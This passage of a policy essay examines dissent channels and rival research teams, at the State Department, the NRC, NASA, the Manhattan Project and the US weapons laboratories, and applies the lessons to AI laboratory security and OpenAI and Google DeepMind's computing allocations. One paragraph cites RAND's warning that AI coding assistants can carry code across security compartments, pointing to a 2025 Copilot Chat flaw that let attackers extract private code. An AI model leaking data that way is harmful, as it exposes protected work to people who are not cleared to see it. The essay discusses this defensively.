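The written protections still existed in 2026. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), reissued in April, says that staff may use the channel without fear of penalty. The department's rules on public statements (State Department, 2026) exempt internal dissent from advance review. But conditions for career diplomats appear to have worsened. Raw Story's *Ex-diplomats warn of looming crisis* (2026) relays an October report, based on accounts from nine current and former employees, that the department was forcing out its most senior officers and promoting people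 it considered more loyal. The same month The Steady State, an advocacy group of former national security officials, requested an inquiry into reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department denies the reports. If they are true, a rule against punishing dissent messages offers little protection, because officers could lose promotions for opinions they never put in a message.

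### Differing views at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants, has to reach a conclusion on each dissent instead of only replying to it. It created its differing professional opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. According to POGO, the process works like this:

1. An employee or contractor disputes a decision the agency has already made. They can stay anonymous by acting through a colleague.
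2. A panel of at least three people reviews the dispute. Where possible they come from outside the chains of command involved, and one comes from a list the dissenter may propose.
3. The panel and the parties agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel then reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior manager, usually an office director or regional administrator, decides. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official.

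In 2006 the NRC added a non-concurrence process for employees who disagree with a draft document. Between 2010 and 2018, staff used it almost 15 times a year and the older process a little over three. The agency had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees in those years, so each year there was about one formal dissent for every 200 employees, around 14 times the State Department's rate. Part of the difference probably comes from the subject matter, since engineers can dispute a calculation without opposing the president's policy.

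The people making the decision can also see non-concurrences. In one staff paper on changes to plant inspections, the NRC told its commissioners that an employee had objected to a proposed way of screening findings and that the staff had considered the objection.

The older process is slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. Dissenters didn't seem to mind, since 89% of those who answered a 2013 survey thought their panel had been timely. They were more worried about whether the process achieved anything. In another survey, every dissenter who responded reported some negative consequences from using it.

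In a well-known case, Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should not operate until its owner had properly assessed newly studied earthquake faults. A panel examined his argument and disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. He did not change the decision, but he got a written technical answer that other engineers could check, which State Department dissenters often do not get.

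The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop in June 2025 where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve the process. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that on March 6, 2026, the NRC introduced a revision meant to shorten each case. The pressure for speed came from outside the agency, through a law and an executive order on faster licensing. An NRC official told Nuclear News that debates over differing views lead to more rigorous decisions, but it is too early to know whether shorter reviews will be as thorough.

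### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers asked more than once for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The damage caused Columbia to break up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

The accident investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave this kind of authority to engineering, safety and medical officials who report through a separate chain from program managers. If the two sides disagree, the dispute moves up both chains, if necessary to the head of the agency. A program manager can sometimes continue in the meantime but must tell the next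 level that the work is proceeding at risk.

This arrangement faced an early test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that they were not ready to approve a launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off some parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their objections and decided to launch. The two did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered in the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery returned safely.

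The dissent served its purpose, although one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. He knew exactly which risk he was accepting and had a plan in case the dissenters were right, while the managers of Columbia's flight had neither that knowledge nor a plan.

In 2025, hundreds of current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, an open letter framed as a formal dissent. It objected to budget cuts and to changes to the technical authority system made for reasons other than safety. Their decision to go public suggests many of them doubted the internal process would be enough.

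### How the powers compare

| | Who must answer | By when | Can the dissenter delay the decision? | Who controls the dissenter's career? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's devil's advocate office | Nobody | No deadline | No | Military intelligence, which it criticizes |
| Team B | The official analysts, in joint meetings | Before the estimate was final | No | Mostly employers outside the agencies |
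| State Department channel | The Policy Planning Staff | 30 to 60 working days | No | The department's leaders and promotion boards |
| NRC non-concurrence | Managers responsible for the document | Before it is final | Briefly | The NRC's ordinary managers |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after a panel reports | Target of 120 days | No, the decision already stands | The NRC's ordinary managers |
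| NASA technical authority | The program manager, then higher officials | Before the decision, in most cases | Often, by refusing a waiver | A separate technical chain |

NASA's technical authorities have the strongest position because a program often needs their approval. Everyone else in the table can only try to persuade. Independence from the people being criticized also matters, but it isn't enough. Team B's members had little to fear from the CIA and were still mostly wrong.

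The power to delay is most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. A laboratory that disbands a team loses people and knowledge it may not get back. Dissenters could have the right to postpone such a decision for, say, 30 days while a panel from other teams reviews it. Judging by the NRC's record, 30 days would be too short for a complicated technical dispute, but a longer delay would tie up staff and computing power each time someone objected. Limiting how often the same person can use the right would make these delays less frequent.

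### Warnings that leaders heard and ignored

In several of these cases, the dissent reached the right officials, who did not act on it. Archer Blood, the US consul in Dhaka, sent a telegram in 1971 urging his government to oppose mass killings by the Pakistani army. Nixon valued his relationship with Pakistan's president, and his administration had Blood reassigned. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus office, used the Dissent Channel to attack the department's policy there. The Alicia Patterson Foundation reports that he lost his position within days.

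In a milder case, the diplomat Joseph Cassidy challenged US political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion. Nobody suppressed his argument or punished him, and he recalled hearing that officials had raised his message at a National Security Council meeting. Long afterwards, staff told him that it had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

Better ways of producing dissent may not help much if people with power rarely act on it. Suppose that when an organization is making a serious mistake, there is an 80% chance that somebody objects, an 80% chance that the objection reaches a person with power, and a 10% chance that this person changes course. Dissent then prevents 6.4% of such mistakes. Making sure that someone always objects would raise the share prevented to only 8%, while tripling the chance that the person changes course, to 30%, would raise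 it to 19%.

But leaders can't act on every warning. Suppose 5 of an agency's 100 assessments are wrong. A unit that has to challenge all of them is right only 5% of the time, so leaders learn nothing new from its objections. A skeptic who objects only when persuaded that an assessment is wrong might challenge 3 of the 5 wrong assessments and 10 of the 95 right ones, and would be right 23% of the time. Israeli commanders may have discounted their devil's advocate in September 2023 partly because contradicting the consensus was his job. A contrarian unit could make its warnings more informative by stating with each one whether it believes its own argument and how strongly.

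A warning with a 23% chance of being right doesn't usually justify reversing a policy, but it may justify a small precaution or a further test. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, US intelligence agencies unanimously estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. CIA director John McCone suspected otherwise and pressed for more spy plane flights, which found the missiles before they were all ready. He didn't have to win the argument about Soviet intentions first. As CIA director, he also had access to the president, which the sergeant in Unit 8200 lacked.

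The equivalent in a laboratory is to let a dissenter request evidence. If a researcher thinks the main approach will fail at larger scale, managers could be allowed to reject the objection but required to run a small experiment that would show who is right. This gives managers an option between ignoring the dissent and giving in to it.

### Why the record is biased

Investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and in a large organization they will nearly always find some. Suppose 100 analysts each have a 3% chance of writing an alarming memo in any given month, whether or not an attack is coming. The chance that at least one of them writes such a memo in the month before an attack is then 95%. Finding that memo afterwards doesn't show that its author had special insight or that leaders were foolish to ignore it. Judging that requires knowing how many similar memos turned out to be wrong,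 and hardly anyone counts those.

Israel had a false alarm in the spring of 1973. The army raised its readiness because of signs that Egypt might attack, although the head of military intelligence said war was unlikely. No attack came, which made his judgment look better and warnings less convincing in the months before Egypt attacked that October.

The opposite bias hides successes. If an objection leads officials to drop a bad plan, there is no disaster for a commission to study, and the officials may not mention the dissenter when explaining the change. Successful dissent is also often informal. Some former senior officials told POGO that few people use the formal channels because they feel able to disagree in other ways. Low use can therefore mean that people speak freely or that they are afraid to, and only surveys or interviews could distinguish the two.

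A laboratory could keep a better record than any of these governments. It would log each formal objection with a prediction and a date, note how managers responded, and have someone outside the dispute check later who was right. The log would have to include mistaken objections. Managers could not use it in performance reviews, or people would object only when they were nearly certain. After a few years the laboratory would know how often its dissenters are right and how often managers listen to the ones who are right.

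## Whether security compartments can serve as independent research teams

A laboratory that works on state secrets already divides its staff into security compartments, each a group of people cleared to know one body of information that is kept secret from others. Sequestered teams are also kept apart, so such a laboratory might hope to get exploratory diversity from barriers it needs anyway.

Security compartments usually can't serve as independent research teams. To protect a project, an organization normally splits it into complementary parts so that nobody can give away the whole, which leaves no two groups working on the same problem. Preserving diversity requires several groups on the same problem, each able to solve it without the others. The table shows who knows what in a hypothetical laboratory with three groups.

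| | Divided for security | Divided for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Group A knows | The training data | All of approach 1 |
| Group B knows | The model's design | All of approach 2 |
| Group C knows | The training method | All of approach 3 |
| A spy in group A can steal | A third of the only approach | All of approach 1 |
| If group A fails | Nobody can finish | B and C carry on |

In the middle column, separation produces no second opinion on anything. It only makes the three parts harder to fit together.

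### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

The best-known compartments are those of the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, its commander, let scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley know only about their own part of the work. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, adds that production workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, did not know what their product was for. According to Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, Groves understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but saw them as one of many components of the project, a view that would naturally lead him to draw boundaries between components.

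Edward Condon, the deputy director of the new laboratory at Los Alamos, resigned over this policy in April 1943. He told the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." He thought it would prevent effective contact with the sites Los Alamos depended on.

Groves wanted compartments inside Los Alamos as well. Oppenheimer instead started a weekly colloquium where groups described their work to each other. Groves objected, and they compromised. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that scientific staff could attend but technicians could not. Groves also barred discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

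Veterans interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* remembered the Los Alamos colloquium as very important. They recalled that speakers explained what they were stuck on, and someone from an unrelated group often had a useful idea. The project's success may have made their memories more favorable, and there is no version of Los Alamos without a colloquium to compare it with. But their account is plausible, because the groups were working on complementary parts of one design and had little to gain from not knowing about each other's work.

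Openness may also have made spying easier. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other, and Hall's material helped confirm what Fuchs had passed on. It isn't clear that compartments would have stopped them, since Fuchs worked on the design of the weapon and any compartment around the design would have included him.

Withholding information between sites could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without understanding how easily it could start a chain reaction. The people who understood this hazard were in other compartments. After a visitor from Los Alamos noticed the problem, the laboratory insisted that Oak Ridge's engineers learn enough to handle the material safely.

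### Parallel routes to the bomb

Groves's sites did pursue rival approaches to one problem, which was producing the material for a bomb. A bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody knew which could be made in time. Berkeley worked on separating uranium-235 with magnets, Columbia on separating it by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, and Chicago on making plutonium in reactors. In late 1942 the project's leaders decided to build full-scale plants for all three. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

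This diversity came from the leaders' decision to fund all three routes, which they could have done while letting the scientists talk freely.

Separation can both protect an idea and delay its use, as happened with a fourth way to enrich uranium, thermal diffusion. The physicist Philip Abelson was developing it for the US Navy. The Manhattan Project's reviewers looked at it in early 1943 and decided against building a plant, and contact with the Navy then lapsed. The Navy's separate budget kept Abelson's work going. In April 1944, more than a year after the review, Oppenheimer reconsidered Abelson's reports and suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves had a plant built at Oak Ridge within months.

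Los Alamos also kept an alternative going internally, despite the colloquium. Its first plan for a plutonium bomb was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, while a small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium made in large reactors would begin its chain reaction too early in a gun. The laboratory switched to implosion, which some of its staff had already worked on for a year. Neddermeyer's group survived because Oppenheimer had assigned people to it, without any secrecy between groups. This fits the models in which assigning approaches works better than restricting communication, but it is a single case, and it is famous because it succeeded.

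Germany's wartime nuclear research had separate teams but little exchange between them. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that it had many small teams and no central committee, and that some reached the same answers as the Americans. Both countries had trouble using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. The American physicists consulted chemists, who knew about impurities such as boron, while the Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project also had far less money. Even so, a faulty graphite test seems to have ended a sound approach despite the number of teams.

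### A second weapons laboratory

In 1952 the US government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, describes their missions as essentially identical, yet Livermore and Los Alamos chose different strategies. The thesis attributes this partly to what the military wanted and to Livermore's position as the "second lab." Congress also supported competition, and an informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. The laboratories therefore had the same problem and a reason to solve it differently, conditions that ordinary compartments don't provide.

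Livermore's first two weapons tests failed in 1953, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead, less than a tenth the size of any existing one, for a submarine-launched missile. Livermore's warhead for the Polaris missile entered service in 1960. A manager who had judged Livermore by its first two tests might have moved its staff elsewhere.

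Competition between Los Alamos and Livermore more plausibly sped up the later, smaller warheads than the first hydrogen bomb. Washington Monthly credits the rivalry with producing the hydrogen bomb sooner, but this is doubtful for the first device, which Los Alamos tested about two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may still have hurried Los Alamos before then.

During the Cold War, the two laboratories regularly competed to design nuclear weapons. Each worked with its own branch of a third laboratory, Sandia, which developed the non-nuclear parts. Nuclear tests showed how well the designs worked, and neither side controlled the results. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories relied more on reviewing each other's work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) concluded that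 both the competitions and the later reviews showed the value of having independent teams use different methods on the same problems. It recommended keeping both design teams and judged that the benefits would probably outweigh the extra cost.

The evidence that cross-review catches mistakes is weaker than this suggests. The National Academies committee found few cases where a review had led to a major change of course. It offered two explanations: the designers are usually right, and when they are wrong, they often discover it themselves while preparing for the review. The committee also found no clear case of a review missing a problem, but it could only have learned of problems that someone later noticed. Reviews can also raise false alarms. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists wrongly concluded that a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, was unsafe and advised against building it.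 The Washington Monthly reports that Los Alamos took this as an insult.

A later competition went wrong in a different way. In the mid-2000s each laboratory, with its branch of Sandia, designed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which had to be easier to manufacture and need no nuclear test. Both designs were innovative, but specialists from the rival laboratories had no chance to criticize each other's ideas, or to answer criticism, before officials saw the final designs. The National Academies committee thought this had reduced the value of the exercise, which also left deep resentment. It recommended setting the requirements and selection criteria for future competitions in writing before work starts. It also wanted the rival experts to review each other's work before anyone presents it to outsiders.

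### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed current plan for compartments in AI research. It concerns the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. A laboratory can lock a trained model on a few servers, but a researcher may be able to explain a valuable technique in a short conversation. The report therefore treats compartments as the main protection and describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

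| Level | Attacker | Separation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | No compartments |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and logged transfers |
| 4 | A state operation with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared databases |
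| 5 | A top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, the other team's leader gives her only a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the transfer triggers an alert because it is the first between those two compartments. At level 4, two people have to approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes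 through administrators who aren't cleared for technical content, and the answer comes back on a storage device that two people control.

Dr. Chen's team and the other team hold complementary parts of one project. The report suggests similar boundaries elsewhere, such as between model designs and data processing, and between research prototypes and finished systems. None of these boundaries separates two groups working on the same problem, although the report leaves each organization to draw its own.

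The level 3 summary shows Dr. Chen how well the recipe works with different data but not how it works. Delayed result sharing does roughly the reverse, because it withholds results but not methods. A laboratory that applied the security rule to rival teams could share discouraging scores while withholding the technical details that would help the receiving team judge them.

The stated burden rises with each security level. Staff notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organization works, with limits on travel, publishing and remote work. The rule against working in two top compartments is especially difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The 20 experts consulted for the report disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but both sides generally accepted that security was needed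 and that strong security was burdensome. These are expert judgments, and nobody measured how much each level slows research.

Some of the stricter security measures would help rival teams stay independent. Removing shared databases makes it harder for one corrupted dataset to mislead every team. Level 5 calls for compartments to use different suppliers, so a fault in one supplier's software is less likely to affect both teams. Access logs would show whether a team had opened another's results, something most laboratories with sequestered teams can only guess.

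At level 4, a laboratory distributes slightly altered versions of its training recipes so that it can trace a leak to the person who received the leaked version. If two rival teams built on different versions, their results might differ for reasons unrelated to their approaches. The laboratory would have to keep altered recipes out of anything used in experiments.

### AI tools that carry ideas between compartments

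Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a laboratory's own AI tools can bypass its compartments. A coding assistant that was trained on all of the laboratory's code, or can search it, may show one team's methods to someone who isn't cleared to see them. They cite a 2025 demonstration of a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from private projects. Their examples are deliberate attacks, and they don't estimate how often an assistant would reveal something by accident.

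An accidental leak between rival teams could be hard to notice. Suppose an assistant learns from team A's code and then suggests team A's design to team B. Team B may adopt it without knowing where it came from. The two teams then appear to have reached the same answer independently, and the laboratory will put too much trust in it.

At level 2 the laboratory controls which techniques may become training data for its models, and at level 4 it bans coding assistants that run outside its own systems. Rival teams would need separate assistants, and neither rule by itself provides them. Even separate copies of one model may suggest similar ideas, as happened in the experiments with AI agents, so giving the teams different models would be safer if good ones are available.

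### Conditions for using a compartment as an independent team

A laboratory could draw its boundaries so that some compartments also work as rival teams. The cases above suggest five conditions:

1. Both compartments work on the same problem and hold everything needed to solve it. Los Alamos and Livermore met this condition, but Dr. Chen's team and the recipe team would not.
2. Each has its own computing power and its own means of evaluating results. If both depend on one evaluation group, a bug there misleads both, and its staff may carry news between them. The laboratory still needs a final test that neither team controls, as nuclear tests once were.
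3. The teams start from different assumptions. Two compartments that receive the same briefing will probably choose the same approach. The informal rule against duplication pushed Livermore away from what Los Alamos was doing, and a laboratory could write such a rule into each team's assignment.
4. The compartments open to each other on a set date. Security compartments normally have no such date, so the laboratory has to arrange the clearances beforehand. Specialists should criticize each other's work before managers choose between the teams, which didn't happen with the Reliable Replacement Warhead.
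5. A few reviewers are cleared for both compartments throughout. They can see when the teams have drifted into the same approach, or when both rely on the same faulty data.

The fifth condition conflicts with the level 5 rule against working in two top compartments, but the rule has an exception for a "tightly related set" of compartments. The laboratory could define two rival teams' compartments as such a set for the reviewers alone, and clear the reviewers for nothing else. Each reviewer would still be a more valuable target for a spy than any member of either team.

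If the laboratory can meet only some of these conditions, the first is essential, because two groups with different parts of a problem do complementary rather than independent work, however much computing power they have.

### More people knowing each secret

Rival teams weaken security because each person has to know more. Suppose a laboratory has 90 researchers, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking everything they know. If the laboratory divides one approach among three complementary compartments of 30, a thief needs a leak from each, which has about a 1.8% chance of happening. If it instead has three complete teams of 30, the thief needs only one leak from the team with the winning approach, which has about a 26% chance.

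All three teams must know some secrets, such as how to train the laboratory's current best model. If 90 people know that secret instead of 30, the chance that it leaks rises from 26% to 60%. Once the teams open their work to each other, the winning approach also has a 60% chance of leaking. The laboratory could reduce that risk by letting only a few specialists from each team read the others' work.

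A laboratory could also divide each team into three compartments of 10, which would reduce the chance of the winning approach leaking piece by piece to about 0.1%. But each team would need at least one person who knew how the pieces fit together, and that person alone would have a 1% chance of leaking. Small teams would also suffer from the lack of contact that made Condon resign. A laboratory might therefore use rival teams only for problems where choosing the wrong approach would be worse than losing the secret.

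### Duplicated errors

Compartments can block warnings as well as results. If one team tries to tell another about a bug in shared software, or an experiment that can damage equipment, a security officer may treat the warning as just an unapproved transfer. The RAND workshop's notes list knowing what does not work among the things that make a technique valuable, so a strict laboratory could classify its failures along with its successes. Teams would then repeat each other's dead ends, as rival firms do in Akcigit and Liu's model.

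The level 3 summary could solve much of this problem. A cleared person would describe the fault and how to check for it, without revealing the approach that exposed it. The laboratory would have to approve such warnings within hours and send them to every team that might need them, without waiting for requests. The staff at Oak Ridge could not have asked about a danger they didn't know existed.

### Leaders who alone see everything

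In a compartmented laboratory, the leaders may be the only people who can see every team's results. If an approach fails once in team A, they may tell teams B and C to avoid it. All three teams then react to the same first result, although two of them have never seen it.

Such a mistake is harder to correct in a compartmented organization than in an open laboratory. Teams B and C can't check team A's experiment, and they may not know that it led to their new instructions. Anyone who objects has to argue against evidence they aren't allowed to read. If the teams later agree with each other, the leaders may take this as confirmation, forgetting that their own instructions caused the agreement.

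The cleared reviewers could help if they don't report to the people who direct the teams. Leaders would have to tell the reviewers whenever an instruction to one team drew on another team's results, and explain why the instruction couldn't wait until the opening date. The reviewers could then read the original experiment and say whether it justified the instruction. Without independent reviewers, the laboratory's research depends on the judgment of a few leaders, even if it has many compartments.

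## What AI laboratories do with exploratory work under pressure

At today's AI companies, as in a compartmented laboratory, a few leaders decide which approaches get computing power. These companies are the closest evidence we have of how a consolidated AI laboratory would treat exploratory work when its leaders want speed. The evidence is lopsided because much of it comes from people who left after losing an argument, while researchers who got what they asked for rarely talk to reporters.

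### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). This was an exploration quota for computing power, although it covered safety research rather than a rival way of building AI.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to 20%, according to about six people who knew its work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew cites a later estimate by *The New Yorker* that the team got 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

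The promise was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units a year, and the company's total then doubled annually to 200, 400 and 800, 20 units a year would be 5.3% of everything the company used over the four years, and five units a year would be 1.3%.

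In practice, the team's share came out of OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between revisions, but Kahn's sources said leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. So the executives who could break the pledge were also responsible for the company's main models.

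The team also relied on one senior defender, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. In November 2023 Sutskever joined a board vote to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this, though another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) relays a report that the company would merge the team into broader research efforts.

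Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's public criticism by describing a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing the models then in development. They may have been right about the research, but the company had made a four-year commitment and changed direction after ten months without saying it was withdrawing that commitment.

Outsiders learned of the shortfall only when the team collapsed. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticized the company, which probably discouraged earlier complaints. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

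OpenAI later disbanded two other small teams, its AGI Readiness group in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The AGI Readiness group studied how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) names eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024.

Some of the abandoned work continued at a rival laboratory. In December 2023 the Superalignment team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike and other members moved to Anthropic, where researchers later gave the same problem to the nine AI agents with assigned starting directions. If the laboratories had been consolidated into one, they would have had no competitor to join.

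### Refused requests after OpenAI's "code red"

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman's memo delayed other initiatives, including advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds autonomous agents to the list, and Gizmodo mentions temporary team transfers. The code red shows how quickly one memo can move people, but the delayed projects were mostly products, so it doesn't alone show that OpenAI cut exploratory research.

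The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a *Financial Times* report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, provides better evidence about research. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who weren't working on language models were often refused or given too few credits to validate their ideas. Too few may be worse than none, because if an underpowered test fails, later reviewers may treat the negative result as a fair test of the idea.

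Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Chen and the employees could both be right, since a long-term project to improve language models is foundational research but doesn't depart from the main approach. A laboratory that wants to track its exploratory diversity should therefore record how much each project differs from that approach, as well as how long it will take.

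One dispute closely resembles the problem in the models. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said leaders rejected his requests for staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his specific approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising. Pachocki may well have been right, but neither man could show that his view was right without a trial. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026.

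In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says that all the major laboratories are refining the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. He blames competition, high salaries that people don't want to risk, and teams with such fixed responsibilities that research across them is difficult. So OpenAI's teams were separate in a sense, but they were working on parts of the same approach.

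### Google's two laboratories become one

Until April 2023 Google owned two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Few companies have come closer to running rival teams at this scale, but the arrangement had drawbacks. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers were making language models too large and training them on too little data. It had trained its Chinchilla model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Days later Google researchers published PaLM, a far larger model trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM's training must have started before DeepMind published, and what its developers knew by then isn't public. But earlier sharing might have saved Google a lot of computing power.

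In the announcement by Google DeepMind (2023), Demis Hassabis told staff that the two laboratories would become "a single, focused unit". He wanted greater speed and simpler decisions. A new scientific board with members from across the organization would oversee research direction, but he did not mention reserving resources for competing approaches. Alba and Love (2023) report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also spoke of "one focused team". A year later, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams into the same unit. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, he credits the merger with speeding up the Gemini models.

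Google caught up for a time, since Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI to declare a code red. But by August 2026 Google's next flagship model was months behind schedule, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having moved well ahead. The same merged organization produced both the recovery and the delay, so neither is good evidence about the merger's effects.

That month Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and some staff told Axios that the once-independent unit was losing influence. Hassabis doesn't seem to have been forced out. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* repeats a report that he had handed over daily management about a year earlier because he found the work unfulfilling.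 The article also cites complaints from researchers who couldn't get enough of Google's own chips while the company sold them to competitors.

Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that Google's focus on Gemini was displacing open-ended science. The five current and former employees it interviewed also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. Because these can also lead researchers to leave, departures are a poor measure of how much exploratory work Google has dropped.

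### Who may see what inside the companies

AI companies also restrict what their own staff can see. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which people working on a secret project could discuss it only with colleagues in the same tent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that his company limited knowledge of its most valuable efficiency techniques to people who needed it. *The New York Times* reported in December 2025 that the group building Meta's most advanced models sat in a separate space beside Mark Zuckerberg's office.

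These barriers protect the main approach from spies and competitors. They could also keep a team without access to that approach from copying it, but leaders who see everything still decide how much computing power the team gets.

Google DeepMind's best-documented limits are on publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarizes a 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Across the industry, such an embargo is in effect an unplanned form of delayed result sharing, though not a very effective one. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay says that breakthroughs spread informally. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew recalls that reasoning methods OpenAI had worked on for years reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months.

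### Researchers who took their approaches elsewhere

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-term research laboratory, but spared the group that worked next to Mark Zuckerberg. The next month Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced that he was leaving to start a company to build world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.

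Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) reports that the founders think automating this research could lead to designs beyond the transformer. Dean said that working outside a public company gave the team room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, invested in the new company and will supply it with computing power. SemiAnalysis says this follows a pattern set by David Silver, another DeepMind researcher, when he left to found Ineffable Intelligence.

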